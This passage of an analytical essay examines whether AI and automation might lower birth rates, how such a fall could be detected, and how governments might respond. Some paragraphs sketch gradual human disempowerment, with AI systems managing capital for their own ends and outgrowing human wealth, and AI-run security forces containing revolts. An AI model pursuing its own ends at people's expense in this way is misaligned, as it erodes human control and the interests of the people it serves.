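Low fertility and automation could also reinforce each other. Fewer births lead to fewer workers, which gives firms a reason to automate, and automation could in turn lower births.

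There is good evidence for the first half of this loop. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) compared countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing by the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55, because younger and middle-aged workers do most of the manual work that industrial robots can take over. Ageing alone explained about 35 per cent of the differences between countries in robot adoption. A rise of 10 percentage points in the ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of three over the period. In 2014 the United States had 8.4 robots per thousand industrial workers, Germany had 17.1 and South Korea had 19.7.

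Automation might instead change who is working, for example by attracting or discouraging migrants. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted ageing from past birth rates, which robots introduced decades later could not have affected, and got similar results. They found no such link for computers or for machines that help workers rather than replace them. This makes it less likely that ageing countries buy more technology of every kind.

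The second half of the loop, in which automation lowers births, is weak. Matysiak and colleagues found that robots had almost no effect on average fertility among employed Swedes. The loop is also slow, because children born in 2027 won't start work until the late 2040s. Any births that AI prevents now therefore can't create a shortage of workers for about twenty years. If a shortage of young workers speeds up AI adoption in the 2030s, it will be because births had already fallen by the mid-2010s.

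Automation that fills vacant jobs is also less threatening than automation that replaces people who have jobs. A Korean factory that buys robots because nobody applies for the work puts no one out of work. But Acemoglu and Restrepo find that ageing countries export their automation technology, which may then compete with workers in countries that have plenty of young people. They also find that ageing lowers labour's share of income in the industries that are easiest to automate, even as productivity rises. Existing low fertility may therefore already be weakening workers' position slightly, apart from any effect AI has on births.

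### Can AI replace the missing workers and ideas?

Jones gives the best-known reason to fear a shrinking population even if each person stays as powerful as before. In many models of economic growth, living standards rise because people discover new ideas, which everyone can then use. In the simplest version, the stock of ideas grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. If population shrinks by a fraction $\eta$ each year, growth shrinks with it, and income per person $y$ approaches a ceiling:

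$$y^*=y_0\,e^{g/\eta}.$$

Here $y_0$ is income today and $g$ is its present growth rate. If $g$ and the rate of population decline are both 1 per cent, income rises to about 2.7 times its present level and then levels off, while the population gradually disappears. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result. If ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, income ends up only 60 to 90 per cent higher than now.

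With the same initial growth of 1 per cent, income levels off at about 3.0 times today's level if world TFR stays at 1.6, and at 2.2 times if it stays at 1.44. If ideas get harder to find, one of Jones's two sets of values gives ceilings 63 and 50 per cent above today's income, respectively. In these models, a 10 per cent fall in births, from a TFR of 1.6 to 1.44, would therefore leave later generations a good deal poorer than they would otherwise be, but no poorer than people are now.

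Other economists expect smaller losses. Weil's *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?* (2026) accounts for pensions, public debt, natural resources and the pace of invention, and concludes that the harm is probably small and would arrive only after a long delay. Raising fertility to replacement would lower living standards for several decades, because children need support long before they work. Nater's *Experts* (2026), an article for the campaign group Population Connection, reports that the demographers Marois and Lutz and the economist Adair Turner think low fertility may bring economic benefits. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The most developed countries have declining birth rates, endangering their economies* (2026) describes a similar argument, that a population's structure, including how educated it is, matters far more than its size.

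The Empty Planet result in Jones's 2022 models depends on the assumption that only people have ideas, and AI weakens it because AI systems now do some of that work. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks growth could well speed up if machines automate intelligence, but he expects "weak links", the steps machines can't yet do, to hold growth back until machines can do nearly all of them. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

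Each remaining weak link is a task for which the economy still needs people, and that need gives them influence. The better AI makes up for missing people, the less companies and governments need the people who are still there. If AI filled the gap successfully, it would remove most of the economic worry about low fertility but strengthen the argument that people will gradually be disempowered.

### Is a smaller or less powerful humanity worse off?

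Some people would welcome a smaller population, most often for environmental reasons. Geruso and Spears reply that it would come too late to help with climate change. Countries need to cut emissions within a few decades, but because of population momentum, a change in births takes longer than that to affect population size much. A smaller population could still help with slower problems, such as the loss of wild land.

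A less powerful humanity might not be worse off either. European aristocrats lost much of their relative power during industrialisation, but many of them, and nearly everyone else, ended up richer. People might similarly own property in an economy run mostly by AI systems and live off it, as retired people live off their savings. If AI systems can be conscious, their interests may also be worth protecting, alongside human control.

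The comparison with aristocrats leaves out their bargaining power. They owned land that others needed, and humans enforced the laws they lived under. People who can neither do useful work nor make a credible threat depend on someone continuing to respect their property. Their share of capital can also shrink without anyone breaking the law. If capital managed by AI systems for their own ends grew by 5 per cent a year and human-owned capital by 3 per cent, the ratio of human-owned to AI-managed capital would halve about every 35 years, more than twice as fast as population halves at a TFR of 1.6. People might still be comfortable, but they would have less and less power to object if that changed.

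### Would people resist?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that disempowerment would proceed so smoothly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, treat society as passive, because they include feedback that worsens disempowerment but leave out feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The workers whom AI threatens now are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so a loss of influence need not happen everywhere at once.

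Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sharp break in society caused by people expecting very powerful AI, possibly before it exists. Fear of losing control could lead people to restrict AI early enough to keep control. In private life, some people may likewise turn against machines that they feel are taking away their freedom, while others may become attached to AI companions.

This is a good objection to any forecast that extends present trends for decades without a political reaction, but it is a weaker reason to expect that such a reaction would succeed. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that states with AI-run security forces could contain a revolt.

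The objection applies less well to births than to jobs. A worker who loses a job to AI knows what happened and whom to blame, and has colleagues in the same position. A woman who reaches 45 with one child instead of two may have no single event to blame and no employer to strike against. So far, governments in rich countries have responded to low fertility with subsidies and newspapers have published worried articles, but people have not revolted.

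## Would an AI-driven fall in births be detected and corrected?

A country with good birth registers would notice a fall in births within a year or two, but proving that AI caused it could take decades. Without that proof, people could object to the fall but not to AI's part in it. Even with proof, a government might be unable or unwilling to reverse the fall.

### Noticing the fall

The United States recorded 3,628,934 births in 2024 and 3,606,400 in 2025. *Births* (Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory, 2026) is based on the 99.95 per cent of 2025 records available by 3 February 2026, so the count was almost complete five weeks after the year ended.

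Even if nothing about American families changed, births would vary slightly from year to year by chance. If births are independent of one another, the typical variation is the square root of their number, about 1,900, which is a tiny share of the total:

$$\frac{\sqrt{3{,}606{,}400}}{3{,}606{,}400}\approx 0.05\%$$

Chance makes the difference between two years vary slightly more, by about 0.07 per cent. A fall of 1 per cent, or 36,000 births, is 13 times as large, so it can't be luck. But births also change for real reasons. They fell by an average of 2 per cent a year from 2015 to 2020 and have fluctuated since, so a 1 per cent fall in one year would be easy to detect but not unusual. It would take another year or two to tell whether the fall was lasting.

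Birth rates are less certain than birth counts because they also depend on estimates of the number of women. In April 2025 the US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) reported that the general fertility rate had risen by 1 per cent in 2024. Three months later, NCHS's *Final U.S. Birth Data Show a 1% Fertility Rate Decrease* (2025) reported that the 2024 rate had fallen by 1 per cent, using updated birth and population figures.

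The problem can be worse at particular ages. Between 2024 and 2025, births to women aged 25 to 29 fell by 0.4 per cent, but their published birth rate fell by 4.4 per cent. These figures imply that the number of women in the age group grew by 4 per cent in a year. Revised population estimates probably explain much of that growth, and anyone looking for AI's effect on young workers could easily mistake the resulting fall in the birth rate for it.

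Much of Africa lacks good birth registers. UNICEF's *Every Child Counted* (2025) reports that nearly half of children under five in sub-Saharan Africa have no registered birth. Demographers rely instead on household surveys, above all the Demographic and Health Surveys. According to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*, the programme began in 1984 as a way to track fertility and later expanded to other topics.

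American funding for these surveys ended in February 2025. Jerving (2026), in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*, reports that the government cancelled a $236.8 million contract and halted more than two dozen surveys. Brookings' *An ode to the Demographic and Health Survey program* lists 18 countries whose latest survey round the cancellation disrupted, including Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The Gates Foundation and other donors have revived part of the programme. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* reports 15 surveys under way, but some countries are still looking for money.

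Even a completed survey can miss a modest change in fertility. Suppose interviewers ask 15,000 women about births in the past three years and record 6,500. Chance alone gives a standard error of about 1.2 per cent. The true figure is larger, perhaps 1.7 per cent, because interviewers visit clusters of neighbouring households, which tend to be alike. Fertility would then have to change by nearly 5 per cent between two surveys for researchers to be confident that it had changed at all.

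Larger changes can go unnoticed too. Timor-Leste's TFR fell from 4.85 to 3.34 between 2010 and 2019. Do the Math's *Whiff after Whiff* (2024) shows that earlier UN projections had expected a similar decline but placed its later stages more than 20 years too late, probably because the data were old and incomplete. Brookings also lists Timor-Leste among the countries with disrupted surveys. These gaps strongly affect estimates of world population, but they matter less for noticing AI's first effects, which are more likely to appear in countries with many office jobs and good registers.

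Even with good registers, completed cohort fertility takes decades to observe. In estimates for the OECD, Pareliussen puts it at 0.72 children for South Korean women born between 2006 and 2010, most of whom are still teenagers. Almost all of that figure is assumed, because Pareliussen uses the previous cohort's birth rates for ages a cohort has not yet reached. Researchers can get earlier evidence by counting the children women have had by 30 or 35. Women who were 22 when ChatGPT appeared will reach those ages in 2030 and 2035.

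### Forecasts that missed in both directions

To say how many births AI prevented, researchers need to know how many there would have been without it. Births were already falling in most countries, so researchers who simply compared births before and after AI spread would attribute to AI a decline that started long before it. A forecast made before AI spread could provide this number if it were accurate, but South Korea's forecasts have been very inaccurate.

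The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries* reports that Statistics Korea, the national statistics office, once projected 450,000 births in 2022, or 320,000 in its pessimistic scenario. The actual number was 246,000. Thompson reports that the UN made a similar error for 2023.

By December 2023 the office no longer expected a quick recovery and forecast that the TFR would fall to 0.65 in 2025, according to The Japan Times (2023). Its forecast from two years earlier, of a low of 0.7 in 2024 followed by a rise, turned out to be nearly right. The TFR bottomed out at 0.72 in 2023, then rose to 0.75 in 2024, as Fortune (2025) reported, and to about 0.8 in 2025.

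| Forecast for South Korea | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births in 2022, Statistics Korea's 2010–2060 projection | 450,000 | 246,000 | 83% too high |
| Births in 2022, its 2015–2065 projection | 411,000 | 246,000 | 67% too high |
| Births in 2023, UN | 350,000 | 230,000 | 52% too high |
| TFR in 2025, Statistics Korea in December 2023 | 0.65 | about 0.80 | 19% too low |

South Korean births have continued to recover. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) reports that births in the first nine months of 2026 were 14.3 per cent higher than a year earlier, and that the TFR reached 0.9 in the third quarter. The UN had assumed that South Korea's TFR would not return to 1 until the middle of the century, according to Our World in Data's *South Korea’s population is set to shrink* (2026). Officials attribute the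 rise to more marriages, a larger number of people in their thirties and more positive attitudes to having children. AI was spreading during the same years, so someone judging by timing alone would conclude that it had raised South Korean births.

The UN has more often overestimated fertility. Finland's TFR fell from 1.86 to 1.36 between 2010 and 2019, while successive UN revisions projected a rise. The Do the Math post selects mainly countries with the steepest falls, which makes the UN's record look worse than it is. A researcher commented on the post that in most of the countries where future births will be concentrated, fertility fell less than the UN had expected.

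These forecast errors are as large as most of AI's plausible effects. Aris reports a shortfall of 9.3 per cent for 37 countries, which is close to the 10 per cent fall in the middle of the range for AI's possible effects. Someone who attributed the whole shortfall to AI would find a large effect even if AI had none.

### What a comparison of workers leaves out

When forecasts are poor, economists usually compare people who are more exposed to a change with people who are less exposed. But AI has reached nearly everyone at about the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research finding that nearly half of American workers use it, and the rest may still talk to a chatbot at home.

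Suppose AI changes births by $c$ in every occupation, and by a further $e_H$ in highly exposed occupations and $e_L$ in less exposed ones. The comparison gives

$$(c+e_H)-(c+e_L)=e_H-e_L,$$

and the common effect $c$ disappears. If worry about the future lowered births by 5 per cent everywhere, and lost jobs lowered them by another 2 per cent in exposed occupations, the comparison would find only the 2 per cent.

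Comparing exposed workers with others can also exaggerate the effect on births. If births fell by 2 per cent among exposed workers and rose by 2 per cent among the others, who had become more attractive as partners, researchers would find a gap of 4 per cent even though total births had not changed. Occupation is also a poor predictor of whether someone has a chatbot as a romantic partner.

### Nineteen years to test the iPhone

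The iPhone went on sale in June 2007. Myers and Hooper published their attempt to isolate its effect on American births 19 years later, in June 2026, and critics still dispute their findings. A woman who was 26 at the launch was 45 when the paper came out, near the end of her childbearing years.

Little of this delay came from waiting for data. The study covers births through 2011, the year the government began publishing coverage maps, so someone could probably have done the same work by about 2014. But the fall in births began at the same time as the Great Recession, which gave researchers a convincing explanation, and they expected births to recover with the economy. They began looking seriously for other causes only after births had failed to recover for years. If a recession arrived while AI was lowering births, researchers could again blame the economy and be slow to look for other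 causes.

A 19-year delay from ChatGPT's release would last until late 2041, and AI has no equivalent of AT&T's monopoly to help researchers. Economists studying jobs have been much faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the gap in young people's employment in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT came out, using monthly payroll records and existing measures of each occupation's exposure to AI. They now publish regular updates. Statistical offices could track births in a similar way.

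### A better monitor

The best starting point for detecting an AI-driven fall in births is a birth register linked to people's jobs. Sweden, Finland and Norway already have such records. The data Myers and Hooper take from American birth records include the mother's age, education, marital status and county, but not her occupation, so the United States would need to link births to tax or payroll data. Linked records show which women had a baby and which did not, so revisions to population estimates can't mislead researchers.

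The monitor should classify people by the job they had before ChatGPT's release. Otherwise a programmer who lost her job and became a teacher would count as unexposed to AI. This doesn't work for people who were still studying then. They matter most, because firms have mainly cut the hiring of beginners, and a graduate who never got a programming job does not appear in the records as a programmer. The monitor should classify them by the subject they were studying in 2022. It should also record the partner's occupation, since men's and women's job losses can affect births differently.

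Researchers would need to choose their measure of exposure before they see the birth data. One index that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, which tracks what people ask the chatbot Claude to do, has had four releases since March 2025, and its results change as people find new uses for AI. A researcher who chose a release afterwards could pick the one that gave the most striking result. They could do the same with the ages, the years and the adjustments for local trends, which were central to the dispute over "16 and Pregnant". Researchers should fix all of these choices in a published plan, along with tests that use false dates before 2022.

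To cover what registers miss, a yearly survey should ask the same people whether they have a partner, how many children they want and expect, and how much time they spend with AI companions. Couples form before they have children, so a change in partnering would show up in the survey before it affected births. Following the same people would help to show whether they gave up dating before or after they started using an AI companion, and whether any fall in births had widened the fertility gap.

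None of this reveals an effect that AI has on everyone equally. To detect one, someone has to deliberately vary people's exposure to AI. A regulator could require a company to launch a new companion app first in regions chosen at random, and researchers could then compare how many single people in those regions and elsewhere found a partner over the next two years. Some users would get round the delay and others would use a different chatbot, so the trial would probably understate the effect. It would still be better evidence than anything available about smartphones.

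### The smallest effect it could find

American women aged 25 to 34 had about 2.1 million babies in 2025. Suppose linked records give an occupation for two-thirds of these mothers, and researchers divide the occupations into a more exposed and a less exposed half, each with $B=700{,}000$ births a year. They compare one year before AI with one year after. The smallest difference they could reliably detect is roughly

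$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{4}{B}+\frac{2\sigma^2}{G}}.$$

The first term is chance variation in four counts of births, one for each half of the occupations in each year. In the second, $G$ is the number of occupations in each half, and $\sigma$ is how far an occupation's birth rate typically drifts from the average for reasons unrelated to AI. The 2.8 means that researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

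With 50 occupations in each half and a drift of 3 per cent, the smallest detectable difference is 1.8 per cent. It would be 0.7 per cent with no drift and 2.9 per cent with a drift of 5 per cent. The 3 per cent drift is a guess, but researchers could replace it by measuring how far occupations drifted apart before 2022. Counting more births would help little in a country as large as the United States, because drift causes most of the uncertainty.

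A difference of 1.8 per cent between the halves implies a larger total effect. If AI lowered births half as much in the less exposed half, births would fall by 1.8 per cent there and 3.6 per cent in the more exposed half, an average of 2.7 per cent. At a TFR of 1.6, that is about 0.04 children per woman, roughly the size of the response to Spain's baby cheque. The monitor could miss anything smaller, including most of the expected effect of the entry-level jobs lost so far.

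A country with a hundredth as many births could detect only a difference of about 7 per cent or more after a year. Pooling five years before and five years after would lower that threshold to 3.4 per cent, provided occupations drifted no further apart over the longer period. Several small countries could get an answer sooner by running the same test together.

The survey would be better at detecting a fall in the share of women with a partner. If it covered 10,000 women in their early thirties each year, of whom 80 per cent had a partner, it could detect a change of about 1.6 percentage points. It would clearly show a fall from 80 to 76 per cent, as in the example where AI companions keep 5 per cent of couples from forming. Researchers would still need the follow-up interviews and the staggered launches to show that chatbots caused the fall.

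A fall in American births of about 0.2 per cent is large enough to detect if nothing else is changing. The fall would have to be more than ten times as large before anyone could attribute it to AI, even with a system that nobody has built yet.

### Weak and strong responses

If researchers did prove that AI had lowered births, a government's chances of reversing the fall would depend on how steerable fertility is, the same property that let AI cause it.

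| | Births respond weakly to policy | Births respond strongly to policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Births respond weakly to technology** | AI adds little to the decline, and governments can do little about the rest | AI adds little, and governments could raise births if they chose to |
| **Births respond strongly to technology** | AI lowers births a lot, and governments can't repair the damage | AI lowers births a lot, but governments can offset it |

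If people's plans for children hardly respond to anything outside the family, AI is not much of a threat to birth rates, but the existing decline would continue and subsidies would not stop it. If those plans respond strongly to all outside influences, AI could lower births substantially, but policy could also raise them. This is somewhat reassuring, because evidence that AI could have a large effect would often also be evidence that governments could counter it.

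Reversing the fall by paying parents would be expensive, but not absurdly so. Births would have to rise by 11 per cent to bring a TFR of 1.44 back to 1.6. If births rose in proportion to the payment, at the rate seen with the Spanish cheque, this would take about €9,300 per child, or twice as much if only half of the response lasted. Recovering from 1.12, the lowest figure in the worst scenario for work and income, would take €36,000 to €71,000 per child. Poland's experience suggests that the true cost could be much higher.

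### Strong technology, weak policy

In the bad case, technology changes the number of births a great deal and policy barely changes it. This is plausible. Someone may use a phone or a chatbot every day from the age of 13, while a baby bonus arrives once, often after the most important decisions have been made. Governments can help pay for childcare, but they can't provide partners. Some changes are also hard for people to undo on their own. A teenager who puts down their phone may still have nobody to go out with, because their friends are all at home on theirs.

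However, the evidence for such a strong response to technology is weak. Even Myers and Hooper's larger estimates imply only about 0.07 fewer children per woman, and the lasting effect may be smaller. Brazil's soap operas may have lowered fertility by about 0.2 children per woman, but from around four. Technology has also raised births in some groups, as broadband did among educated German women.

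The idea itself also has a problem, because policy includes rules about technology. If the design of companion chatbots strongly affected whether people found partners, a law that changed the design should also have a strong effect. China's draft rules on emotional dependence show that a government can at least attempt this. Such a law would fail if people used foreign apps instead, or if the harmful features could not be separated from the useful ones. It might also come too late. A generation that grew up seeing few couples and few babies could go on living that way after the technology had changed, much as small families stayed normal in China after the one-child policy ended.

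A fall in births caused by lost income would be easier to correct. If AI cut wages while making the economy richer, a government could tax the gains and pay parents. A payment the size of Spain's in 2007 would also be larger relative to what a parent could earn, so people might respond to it more than Spaniards did. An uncorrected fall is therefore most plausible if the cause is a change in courtship or in what young people want from life.

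A woman who is 30 when births start to fall has perhaps only ten years in which a new policy could help her. Governments can pay for nurseries or fertility treatment before they know why births fell, because these help some people whatever the cause. They would need much better evidence to restrict a popular product against the wishes of its makers and users, so a delay of 19 years would do the most harm there.

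### Would a state that needs no workers still want births?

Governments have usually cared about birth rates because they affect things the state wants, such as economic growth. In the early 1960s, South Korea's planners worried that the population, growing by 2.9 per cent a year, was outpacing incomes. As *From ‘Two is Enough’ to ‘Please Have One’* (2026) recounts, the state set out to reduce births to speed up economic growth. It now spends heavily to raise them, because it fears having too few workers and too many pensioners. If AI did most of the work, the state's needs would change again.

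Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person costs the state €300,000 over a lifetime in schooling, health care and pension, and pays €400,000 in taxes. The state gains €100,000 from each birth. If AI halves what people earn and pay in tax, the state loses €100,000 per birth, and more if it also pays everyone a basic income. It would then gain financially from fewer births, so gradual disempowerment could make low fertility harder to correct.

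But governments have other motives for raising births. In *Downside of Fertility*, Goldin argues that current American interest in birth rates is not mainly about economic need. Some politicians see births as a substitute for immigration, and some want to restore traditional families. In 2025 the Trump administration issued an order meant to make in vitro fertilisation cheaper and easier to get, and backed the idea of baby bonuses, according to Fortune (2026). Neither motive depends on a shortage of workers, so both could survive in an automated economy, although they favour some families over others.

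Alaska is a more encouraging example of a government funded partly by oil. Its dividend probably raised births for a time, and the state keeps paying it because residents like the money and vote. As long as elections still decide how governments spend money, people who want children can demand help with having them, whether or not that help benefits the treasury.

They may be outnumbered, though. Under official projections, 47.7 per cent of South Koreans will be 65 or over by 2072. Voters of that age might favour spending on pensions and health care over nurseries, unless enough of them want grandchildren.
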